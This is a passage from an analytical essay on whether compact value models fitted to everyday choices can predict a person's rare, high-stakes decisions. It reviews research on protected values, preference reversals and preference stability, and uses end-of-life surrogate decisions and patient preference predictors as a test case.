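Many people say that they hold values of this kind. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, define protected values as those that resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. They suggest that these values come from rules about actions, such as "do not destroy species", and not from how bad the results would be. In five studies, they found that people who refused to trade a value also tended to

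- treat small and large violations as equally bad,
- care about their own part in a violation, beyond its results,
- see the value as a moral obligation,
- feel angry at the thought of a trade, and
- deny that anyone really needs to make one.

A compact value model can have trouble representing people whose judgment of a loss isn't proportional to its size, or depends on whether they caused it. A model that multiplies a weight by an amount predicts that a person will judge destroying ten forests to be ten times as bad as destroying one. If it scores only results, it also treats a loss the person causes the same as one they fail to prevent.

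In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react to taboo trade-offs, in which somebody else puts a price on such a value. In one experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups, from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged routine exchanges, such as paying for food or a house cleaner, and taboo ones, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt a child. On a scale of 1 to 7, their moral outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine exchanges and 4.48 for the taboo ones.

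The taboo exchanges outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists, but libertarians hardly minded them. The groups differed much less on the routine exchanges, though socialists objected somewhat more than the others, and liberals disliked paying for doctors and lawyers more than conservatives did. A model fitted only to routine exchanges could therefore give a libertarian and a conservative nearly the same weights, and so make the same prediction for both about selling a kidney. Because whole groups shared the difference, a compact model could have learned it as a factor, but only from data that included questions about taboo exchanges.

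In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy called Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. Some read that the director found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he agonised over it. Outrage averaged 1.51 when he saved Johnny quickly and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then spent the money on the hospital's other needs. In another version, the director had to choose between two dying boys, and long deliberation reduced outrage from 4.37 to 3.18.

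A model that scores only outcomes would miss the difference between the two directors who saved Johnny. The result also suggests that some people would object to an assistant that calculated a price for a taboo trade at all, even if it then turned the offer down. But the participants were judging an imaginary stranger. Tetlock and colleagues say that a community may proclaim a value infinite while its members make choices that contradict this.

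### Refusals that weaken under questioning

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people's refusals to accept an action, however great its benefits, are as absolute as they sound. In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes from a maker that uses child labour. On average, they refused 57% of the actions in this way. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify each action they had refused. They could do so in about half of the cases, but withdrew only about 10% of their refusals.

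In a later experiment, some of the 63 participants had to look for exceptions to half of their items, and the other half served as a comparison. The share of values they called protected fell from 48% to 34% on the items they had to question and barely changed on the others (46% and 47%). People seem not to look for exceptions unless asked, and they keep many of their refusals when they do look.

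The exceptions people thought of after calling a value protected are also weak evidence about whether they would give it up for money. Most of these exceptions (20 of 33) involved giving up some of a thing to save more of the same thing, such as a few lives to save many. Ruth might agree to sell her parents' garden to pay for repairs to their house, and still refuse to sell the house for any sum.

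Refusals weakened more when Baron and Leshner varied the risk. They asked 49 people whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause deaths or extinctions, or only stomach aches. The table shows how often participants approved the wheat when its benefit was certain, both for cases in which they called the harm unacceptable at any level and for all other cases.

| Chance of harm | Approval, no protected value | Approval, protected value |
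|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

If a harm were infinitely bad, a one in ten million chance of it would be infinitely bad too, so nobody with a truly absolute value should have approved that risk. In a third of the protected cases (43% minus 10%), people accepted this risk, the smallest tested, but refused a risk of 1 in 1,000. If they were weighing the harm against the benefit, they must have thought the harm was between 1,000 and ten million times as bad as the benefit was good. Baron and Leshner mention that people may instead treat very small chances as zero. In 57% of the protected cases, people did not approve even the smallest risk.

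Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". The phrase fits the claim that a value is infinite, because people often abandon that claim. It fits the value itself less well, because a harm that counts 1,000 times as much as the benefit would still decide almost any choice where the harm was certain. They acknowledge that a value can stay strong after yielding, and they caution that their results do not bear on how people actually behave.

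There is some evidence that people with protected values do pay attention to quantities. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, found that such people seemed less sensitive to quantities than others when asked one way and more sensitive when asked another. They compare this to the owner of an heirloom, who may be reluctant to sell at any price but, after deciding to sell, may want the best possible price out of the same respect for the heirloom. If Ruth feels that way about her parents' house, a high offer would matter little while she is deciding whether to sell and a great deal afterwards, so a single weight on money can't describe her choices at both stages.

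These experiments make a weighted sum more defensible as a compact model of a person's values than it first seemed. People may accept many of the trades they refuse if they are offered enough, so a very large weight could represent those refusals, but that weight is difficult to learn.

### How a strong refusal can look like no preference

Suppose the model has a factor for selling something that belonged to one's parents. Every option in Ruth's two years of groceries, flights and meetings scores 0 on it. So the factor contributes

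w × (0 − 0) = 0

to every difference in score, whatever the weight w is. Weights of 0, −7 and −1,000 therefore fit her choices equally well. A fitting method that penalises large weights will pick the smallest, which is 0. The assistant would then treat Ruth as indifferent to selling her parents' things, when it has simply never seen her face the question.

People who refuse an option outright may avoid situations where it is offered, so the data never show them rejecting it. Suppose Omar would never eat meat, so he only eats at vegetarian restaurants. His assistant has records of hundreds of meals, but none in which he turned down a meat dish. Someone with a mild preference for vegetables would leave more evidence of it, because they would sometimes choose a vegetable dish from a menu that also included meat.

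Most protected values may not show up in everyday choices. *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, a review of the research, argues that protected values rarely forbid inaction, because a duty to prevent every violation could create infinite obligations. If a value only forbids certain acts, a person can honour it on most days by doing nothing, which gives the assistant nothing to record. But the evidence is mixed. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave people environmental dilemmas and found that protected values were more often linked to a duty to act. A person with such a duty might donate or volunteer, and the assistant could record those choices.

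Everyday choices may put a value at too little risk to show how much a person cares about it. Someone might think a certain harm is a million times as bad as an ordinary purchase is good. If the purchase carries a one in ten million chance of that harm, the expected harm is a tenth the size of the benefit. Ordinary inconsistency in choosing between products could easily hide a difference that small. If a rare choice made the harm certain, the harm would be a million times the size of that benefit, but a model that had rounded its weight to zero would leave it out of the prediction.

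Some refusals to weigh money against other values do affect ordinary spending. According to *The price of not putting a price on love (2016)*, people avoid weighing money against love when they buy things for those close to them. They don't look for cheaper options or ask for a lower price, so they spend more, and the effect appeared in fairly routine purchases too. An assistant might notice that Ruth never compares prices when she buys things for her parents. But if its model includes price and quality but not the recipient, it would probably conclude that she likes expensive things.

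## Checking whether preferences stay the same when context and stakes change

A model can include every relevant factor, combine them by the right formula and still mispredict what Ruth would do with the house if she weighs the factors differently in that decision than in ordinary choices. Compact value models usually assume that the weights stay the same. Psychologists have been collecting evidence against this assumption for more than fifty years, and economists have disputed much of it.

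### Fixed weights and weights that depend on context

Let x be the list of differences between two options, one for each factor. A person with fixed values prefers the first option whenever

w · x > 0

with the same weights w every time. If a model mispredicts such a person, a richer model can fix the problem, with more factors, product terms or better estimates of w. Someone who forms preferences while choosing is better described by

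w(c) · x > 0

where the weights depend on the context c. The context might include the person's mood, the other options on the list, the wording of the question or the size of the stake. A model with a single set of weights will then learn something close to the average of w(c) over the contexts in its data.

Suppose Ruth often decides whether to sell something old, and only money and sentiment matter to her. The score for selling is the money gained times its weight, minus the sentimental value lost times its weight. In the working week, her weights are 3 for money and 1 for sentiment. At weekends, both are 2, so the averages are 2.5 for money and 1.5 for sentiment. When the item is her parents' house, her weights are 1 for money and 4 for sentiment.

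| Item and context | Money gained | Sentiment lost | Ruth's score for selling | Score with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, working week | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Bicycle, weekend | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Records, working week | 1 | 4 | −1 | −3.5 |
| Records, weekend | 1 | 4 | −6 | −3.5 |
| Parents' house | 30 | 20 | −50 | 45 |

The average weights predict all four everyday choices correctly, but they score selling the house 45 points higher than keeping it. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that gap into near certainty that Ruth would sell, when she would actually keep the house. Learning separate weights for weekdays and weekends wouldn't help, because both sets also score selling higher.

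An analyst can always rewrite w(c) as fixed weights by treating the context as another factor, such as by multiplying sentiment by a marker for "family home". So we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether Ruth's values are fixed. It seems more useful to ask whether she would accept the change of context as a reason to weigh the factors differently. If sentiment counts for more because her parents lived in the house, her values may be stable and the model may just lack data. If her answer depends on whether the buyer asks "Will you sell?" or "What is your price?", she would probably not call the wording a reason, and it is unclear which answer expresses her values.

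### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The modern debate began with experiments on almost exactly this change of wording. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average.

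In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If their values were fixed, they should have asked more for the bet they had picked. But 127 put the higher price on the riskier bet every time they had picked the safer one. In the second experiment, participants stated buying prices instead. In the third, 14 students played for real money and made every choice and set every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. The table gives the rates of reversal, calculated from the published proportions.

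| Experiment | Priced the riskier bet higher after picking the safer one | Priced the safer bet higher after picking the riskier one |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and urged them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter showed how to take their points by repeatedly selling them the riskier bet at the price they had set, swapping it for the safer bet they preferred, and buying that back at the lower price they had set for it. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

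*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews later tests of preference reversals. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 ways in which the result might be an artefact, and in 1979 they ran experiments meant to discredit it. They paid people for good decisions, controlled for the order of the tasks and allowed answers of "indifferent", but the reversals persisted. Reversals also appeared among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

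The leading explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to whatever is already in dollars, which raises the weight on money in the notation above. People seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little. When researchers replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes and dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without risk. In another experiment, people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but put a higher price on the later payment 75% of the time.

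An assistant could easily run into this. Ruth's assistant has learned from her choices, and a buyer may ask it for the price of the house. Ruth might also mention a price in conversation and then refuse when somebody offers it.

People's choices also depend on which options they see. *Context-Dependent Preferences* (Tversky and Simonson, 1993) describes a study in which people split about evenly between a Minolta camera at $170 and a better one at $240. When other people could also choose a third camera at $470, 57% of them took the $240 one. If each camera had a fixed score for each person, a third camera could only take buyers away from the other two. The options shown are therefore part of the context, and an assistant that searches for houses usually chooses which ones the person sees.

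### How much of this is noise

People may reverse their preferences simply because they answer inconsistently. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which everyone makes errors at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing, and their data ruled it out. But *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examines more complicated forms of noise.

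Suppose everyone truly prefers the safer of two bets. They pick it 90% of the time, but pricing is harder, and they price it higher only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, 36% of people will pick the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, and 6% will do the opposite. One kind of reversal is then six times as common as the other, even though nobody's preference has changed. Stable preferences require only that each person's more likely answer is the same under both methods.

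O'Donoghue and colleagues applied such tests to 323 earlier experiments and 424 built from newer data. In roughly 70% to 80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when pricing, the usual finding. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. So a gap between choices and prices is much weaker evidence of constructed preferences than psychologists thought.

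The same researchers then ran a more powerful test, which links each person's choices to that person's own prices. It rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The test assumes that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, so some rejections may have occurred because that assumption failed. The shifts between choosing and pricing also had no consistent direction. When the options were a sure amount and a lottery with two outcomes, people tended to be more cautious when choosing, but with three outcomes they tended to be more cautious when pricing. A developer could correct a consistent shift with a single extra term, but would have to learn these shifts separately for each kind of question.

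Noise also explains the original experiment less well than it explains the later totals. The students rated how strong each preference was, and the average was close to "strong" both for preferences they later reversed and for those they didn't. If noise explains their reversals, many of them often picked the bet they liked less while reporting a strong preference for it.

### Larger payoffs and real consequences

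People can choose differently when the stakes change, even if the question stays the same. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between two lotteries. The safer one paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the better prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last, so most people start with the safer lottery and switch at some point. A later switch means more aversion to risk. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90.

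A common formula for the value of an amount of money x is

u(x) = x^(1 − ρ)

where ρ, a number below 1 in this version, measures a person's aversion to risk. Multiplying every payoff by k multiplies every value by the same number, k^(1 − ρ), so the switch should stay where it was. With hypothetical payoffs, it hardly moved. With real cash, people became sharply more averse to risk. A model fitted to choices over a few dollars would have underestimated their caution, and asking them to imagine larger sums would not have exposed the error. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* reads the results the same way: answers to questionnaires and choices over small sums don't predict choices over large ones well.

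Holt and Laury's experiment made it hard to separate the effect of higher stakes from the effect of task order. Most participants did a low-paying task for real, then a high-paying one hypothetically, then the high-paying one for real, and finally the low-paying one again. Harrison and colleagues (2005) objected in a comment that the earlier tasks could have affected the later ones. Holt and Laury had included the last task as a check, and people's answers did match those from the first. But people might have repeated their answers to look consistent, and by then they had won different amounts. Holt and Laury (2005) accepted that the order could bias the estimates and ran a new experiment in which each person saw only one payment condition. Both teams found that people become more averse to risk as real payoffs rise, so the dispute is mainly about the size of the effect.

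This is compatible with fixed values. A person might have a stable attitude to money that the simple formula describes badly, and a more flexible formula could capture it, given data from high-stakes choices. But the largest prize in the experiment was about $350, far less than the price of a house. We also can't predict what Ruth would do just from knowing that she becomes more cautious, because it isn't obvious whether selling or keeping the house is the cautious choice.

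People can also make different moral choices when a dilemma is real rather than hypothetical. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) let people choose between allowing five mice to receive an electric shock and redirecting the shock to a single mouse. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. People who only imagined the situation were twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse as people who faced it. For those who faced it, answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did.

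In *What We Say and What We Do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) studied a choice between keeping money and sparing another person from shocks. Real decisions contradicted hypothetical ones, but the gap narrowed as the researchers added detail to the hypothetical version. Some of the difference may therefore come from people not fully imagining the real choice, which better questions could reduce. Neither study had people decide about their own lives, so they provide little evidence about how far Ruth's stated plans for her house would hold.

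### How often people repeat their own moral judgments

If people form preferences on the spot, they should sometimes answer the same question differently on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and features in a different order.

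The larger of the two studies had 52 participants after exclusions. Nearly all of them agreed about three of the repeated pairs, and people gave their own usual answer to those pairs more than 99% of the time. On the three pairs that divided people, they gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. Only five participants never changed an answer.

The changes were mostly in close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and found that answers to the divisive pairs were steadier when that person's weights gave the two patients more different scores. This is encouraging for compact models, because a mistake in a close call matters little by the person's own values, even when the decision is about a kidney.

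However, the model gives each person one set of weights for all the sessions, so someone who strongly favoured patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday would average out to a tie, just like someone who was torn on both days. For one of the pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for other answers, which suggests hesitation more than a firm change of mind.

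Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. The figures below are for their logistic regression models.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 82.7% |
| Different people, all sessions pooled | 77.7% |
| An artificial decision-maker that always follows the same rule | 89.3% |

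The artificial decision-maker shows that fitting alone can produce about 11 points of disagreement, because one session supplies so few choices. For the real participants, models from different sessions disagreed by about seven points more. A model of Ruth from one session would match her model from another only five points better than the models of two different people match each other. That gap would probably be wider if both comparisons used equal amounts of data, because the models of different people were fitted to pooled sessions, which makes them more precise.

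Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also trained a model on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted weights were both unstable than for the 147 whose answers and weights were both stable. For the unstable group, errors also tended to increase with the number of choices since training. These changes occurred within two weeks, whereas Ruth's assistant relies on two years of data.

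Many participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue, which an assistant should ignore, or people working out what they care about, which it should learn from. The choices alone don't show which, but interviews can help. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds while explaining their reasons about whether a feature mattered. For two of them, the feature was the patient's dependents.

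Chatbot ratings follow a pattern similar to the one in the kidney studies, though the evidence comes from a tiny sample. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their consistency on pairs where they had first called one answer "slightly better" was so low that the researchers used only the "much better" judgments to test their models.

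Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers can look almost random when they are asked again months later. Inconsistent ratings did not average out in data on harmful content. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts.

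### Preferences that people discover with practice

Plott, who had set out to refute the reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need experience to find them. Their first answers in an experiment are partly impulsive, but with practice and feedback their choices come to reflect those preferences. Reversals would then be mistakes people make because they lack experience with the task.

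There is good evidence that practice reduces preference reversals. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied the effects of payment, repetition and feedback inside and outside markets. Slovic, who favours the view that preferences are constructed, accepts that they and another team eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) more cautiously say the reversals were reduced. Payment alone did much less, as Grether and Plott had found.

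But trading in a market where inconsistency loses people money might make them consistent without revealing preferences they already had. A trader who loses money by pricing the riskier bet too high has to make prices and choices agree, and could change either. One way to test whether people discover their preferences would be to have one group practise with choices and another with prices, then see whether both arrive at the same answer.

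Even if Plott is right, his view gives mixed support to the assistant. Ruth buys groceries every week and finds out within days whether she likes them, so her everyday preferences should be well settled, which helps explain why a compact model might fit them. But she will sell her parents' house only once, with no practice, and may not know for years whether she chose well. The sale therefore lacks the conditions that would make her preferences stable, even though the assistant relies on stable preferences most for choices like this.

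Rare choices can still reflect stable preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research in which making a choice changed people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. A strong attachment to a family home could therefore be more stable than a preference for one yoghurt over another, even if the person has never had to make a decision about the home.

### What to predict when there is no preference yet

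Slovic quotes an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." If Ruth's preference about the house is like the third umpire's pitches, it doesn't exist until she makes the choice, so at midnight, while she is still on her flight, she has no preference for the assistant's prediction to match.

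The assistant then needs a different target, such as the choice Ruth would make after thinking it over with the relevant facts in front of her. She could actually make that choice, so a prediction about it can be right or wrong. But someone has to decide how long she reflects, what she learns and who asks her, and her answer might depend on those too. The assistant could consider many reasonable ways for her to reflect and estimate the share in which she would sell. If the share is 95%, it hardly matters that she hasn't decided yet. If it is 55%, the accurate prediction is that she could go either way, and an assistant that confidently predicts she will sell is wrong even if she eventually does.

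Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts can reflect a real but weak preference. They want to distinguish this from answers that vary because the person has no view, or because the wording or order of the options changed. They list four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, survives rewording, predicts behaviour and fits with the person's related attitudes. A preference formed during reflection could show all four afterwards, even if the person didn't hold it before.

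Acting on a preference can change it. Whether the assistant sells the house or keeps it, Ruth may come to think that choice was right. If she later says she is happy with the decision, that is only weak evidence that the assistant predicted her preference correctly.

An analyst can also estimate how far people's inconsistency limits a model's accuracy. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a question with probability q each time, independently. The best possible model always predicts the usual answer, so its accuracy is q. Two of the person's own answers agree with probability

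a = q² + (1 − q)²

which gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For the divisive kidney pairs, q was about 87%. Two answers from the same person would agree only about 77% of the time, so a model can match a person's answers more often than the person's own repeated answers match each other. If someone's answers agree 80% of the time when questions are repeated, the formula gives a limit of about 89% for a model's accuracy.

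The true limit is lower than the formula gives when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a person always repeats their answer to half of the questions and answers the rest at random. Their answers will agree 75% of the time, and the formula gives a limit of 85%, but no model can average more than 75%. Someone judging a compact value model would therefore want to know how often people repeat their answers to the hard questions specifically. Without that, a score of 75% could mean that the model predicts the person as well as possible, or that it gets a quarter of their consistent choices wrong.

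## Examining end-of-life treatment choices as a test case

Hospitals regularly face a real version of the problem with Ruth's house. A patient is unconscious or confused, a treatment decision can't wait, and the patient has left no instructions that cover it. Most US states then direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made.

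End-of-life treatment choices are the closest available test of whether anyone can predict a person's rare, high-stakes choices. Each person faces few of these decisions, a mistake can be fatal, and the right answer depends on personal values, such as how much pain someone would accept to live longer. But enough patients face them for researchers to study. Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make key medical decisions when they come up.

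### How often surrogates are right

Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient in a coma, so most researchers study people who can still decide. Each person says which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and a surrogate independently predicts the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the person in a coma and on a ventilator for months, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops.

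*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and discussing treatment with the patient beforehand didn't help either. In several studies, doctors did worse than surrogates.

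Surrogates may be wrong partly because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most people's end-of-life care preferences are stable, but that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. A surrogate who accurately remembers an old conversation could therefore still be wrong. Even so, 68% accuracy is low for people who often know the patient well, and a model doesn't have to be very good to match it.

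### One rule for every patient

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a statistical model could match surrogates, and they started with about the simplest model possible. Surveys had found that most Americans consider a life without the ability to reason, remember or communicate to be no better than death. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would refuse life support in a coma with no chance of recovery. Many people also want treatment if it has at least a 1% chance of returning them to a state they find acceptable. The researchers combined these findings into one rule:

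- If the patient has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate after a life-saving treatment, predict that the patient wants it.
- If the chance is smaller than that, predict that the patient would refuse.

Some scenarios described the chance of recovery with words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. For these, the researchers applied the rule according to whether the description was positive or negative.

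In the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect this is because these scenarios were easier. Many involved the patient's current health or familiar situations such as a coma. The comparison also left out health states that the surveys hadn't covered, where the rule had no basis for a prediction.

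This result is good evidence for simple models, because a single consideration predicted life-and-death choices as well as the patients' surrogates did. A high-stakes choice can be easier to predict than an everyday one if the same consideration outweighs everything else for most people.

But the rule is not a compact value model, because it contains no number for the individual patient. It makes the same prediction for everyone in a scenario, and its accuracy there is the share of people who give that answer. Its success shows that people largely agree about comas, but gives no reason to think that personal weights would predict their disagreements. The rule also came from surveys about life support, so an assistant that had only watched these people shop could not have discovered it.

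The rule and the surrogates can be equally accurate but wrong about different patients. Suppose 100 patients are in a coma with no chance of recovery and, as in the survey, 75 would refuse life support and 25 would want it. Suppose also that surrogates are right about three quarters of the patients in each group.

| | Right by the rule | Right by surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| 75 patients who would refuse | 75 | 56 |
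| 25 patients who would want life support | 0 | 19 |
| All 100 patients | 75 | 75 |

The rule is wrong about every patient who would want life support. These patients are unlikely to be a random quarter of the population, since Shalowitz and colleagues note that some religious and cultural groups have systematically different end-of-life preferences. A hospital that relied on the rule alone would repeatedly misjudge members of those groups. The rule can also be wrong about people who would keep their mental abilities but find the outcome unacceptable for another reason, such as paralysis, or who object to an invasive procedure. Shalowitz and colleagues wanted to add such considerations, along with characteristics like age and gender, but lacked the data.

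The more people disagree about a treatment, the more personal information could improve on predicting the same choice for everyone. In *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, a survey of 1,430 Swiss adults aged 58 and over, 92.2% would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they faced a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. Predicting refusal for everyone would be wrong for about 8% of them, so even a perfect personal model could improve accuracy by only about eight percentage points. But only 58.6% wanted resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, so personal information could improve predictions of that choice much more.

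### Predicting who wants resuscitation

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models can predict answers to the resuscitation question. The researchers trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the same survey programme. One used demographic data, one used information that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and one added richer information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, measured by repeatedly training a model on four fifths of the participants and testing it on the rest. All three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did.

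The model's accuracy is less impressive when compared with the share of people who gave the more common answer. In another analysis of the Swiss survey, 65.2% wanted resuscitation. If the share among the 1,811 participants was between 58.6% and 65.2%, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right equally often. The best model would then have improved accuracy by between five and 12 percentage points, removing between 16% and 29% of the errors made by that simple prediction. This gain is useful, but predicting the more common answer for everyone would achieve most of the model's accuracy.

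Even the demographic model beat the partners, which again shows how low the human baseline is. But 70.6% is the highest of the three models' scores, so it doesn't show how much the richer personal information improved on demographics alone. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a race to build more personalised predictors, on the hypothesis that more detailed data will bring them closer to patients' true preferences. Testing that hypothesis requires comparing the models with each other as well as with partners.

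Predicting these answers correctly may also not be enough to serve the patient. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) asked the Swiss participants how likely a 70-year-old given resuscitation outside a hospital is to later leave the hospital alive. Only 9.3% judged the chances correctly, and people who overestimated them were more likely to want resuscitation. Suppose Omar says yes because he thinks resuscitation usually works. A model that predicts his "yes" would be correct, but he might say no after a doctor explained the odds.

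### Agreement before and after the model's answer

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. They built a prototype that used the language model GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions on a person's behalf, and 15 people tried it in workshops. Each participant first chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how they would weigh a longer life against pain and against cost. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness.

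Participants recorded their own choice in each scenario before seeing the model's recommendation and reasons, then said whether they agreed with the recommendation. Their stated preferences and their responses to one scenario went into the model's instructions for the next.

Participants agreed with the model in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those 65 the participant had chosen the opposite before reading the model's recommendation. The model therefore matched 56 of the 75 choices that people made on their own (74.7%). NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page for a similar tool, cites the 86.7% figure as the result of an early prototype.

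Participants came to accept the model's answer in almost half of the 19 cases where it had differed from theirs. Sim and colleagues suggest that the model's detailed reasoning may have helped them reflect. It may also have persuaded them, or they may have deferred to a fluent explanation. If people partly construct their preferences while choosing, their later agreement can't show whether the model predicted their preferences or influenced them. Ruth's assistant has to decide while she is on her flight, so the relevant figure is the lower one, which excludes these changes of mind.

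The published choices also allow a comparison with the commonest answer in each scenario.

| Scenario | Wanted resuscitation (of 15) | Commonest answer right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable infection | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, one to two years to live | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Nursing home, with concerns about cost and care | 6 | 9 | 12 |
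| Weeks to live, family in conflict | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| All scenarios | 32 | 53 | 56 |

Overall, the model predicted only three more choices correctly than guessing the most common answer, which was right 70.7% of the time. That baseline has a slight advantage because it comes from the same 15 people's answers. In the two scenarios that divided people most, where personal information should help, the model got 24 of 30 choices right, against 17 for the baseline. It lost some of that gain in the chemotherapy scenario, where it recommended resuscitation for five of the 12 people who had refused it. With only 15 participants, both differences could be due to chance.

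The chemotherapy scenario also shows a limit of the one-rule predictor. The patient is bedbound and needs help with daily activities, but the description doesn't mention any loss of mental ability, so the rule would presumably predict that everyone wants resuscitation. It would be wrong about 12 of the 15.

Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one of their stated preferences during the session. Their preferred activities were fairly stable, but their goals of care and their ratings for pain and cost changed more, especially after a scenario that raised a new dilemma. One participant lowered the pain and cost ratings from 5 to 1 after the nursing home scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be a burdensome way to prolong life. A compact value model stores ratings like these, and for this person a single new scenario changed both by almost half the scale.

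### Learning from a person's earlier answers

A predictor could also learn from a person's own answers to similar dilemmas. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Including examples of a person's choices in a language model's instructions did little or nothing to improve its predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted separately to each person's 20 examples was right 82% of the time in the version that required a choice and 76% in a version that allowed indecision.

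Twenty examples were enough to predict many choices in a grave matter, which supports models that learn from few answers. This result also means that a language model's failure to personalise doesn't prove that the examples lack the necessary information. However, the new choices had the same structure as the examples, and the people were deciding about strangers' treatment, not their own.

### The dispute over personalised predictors

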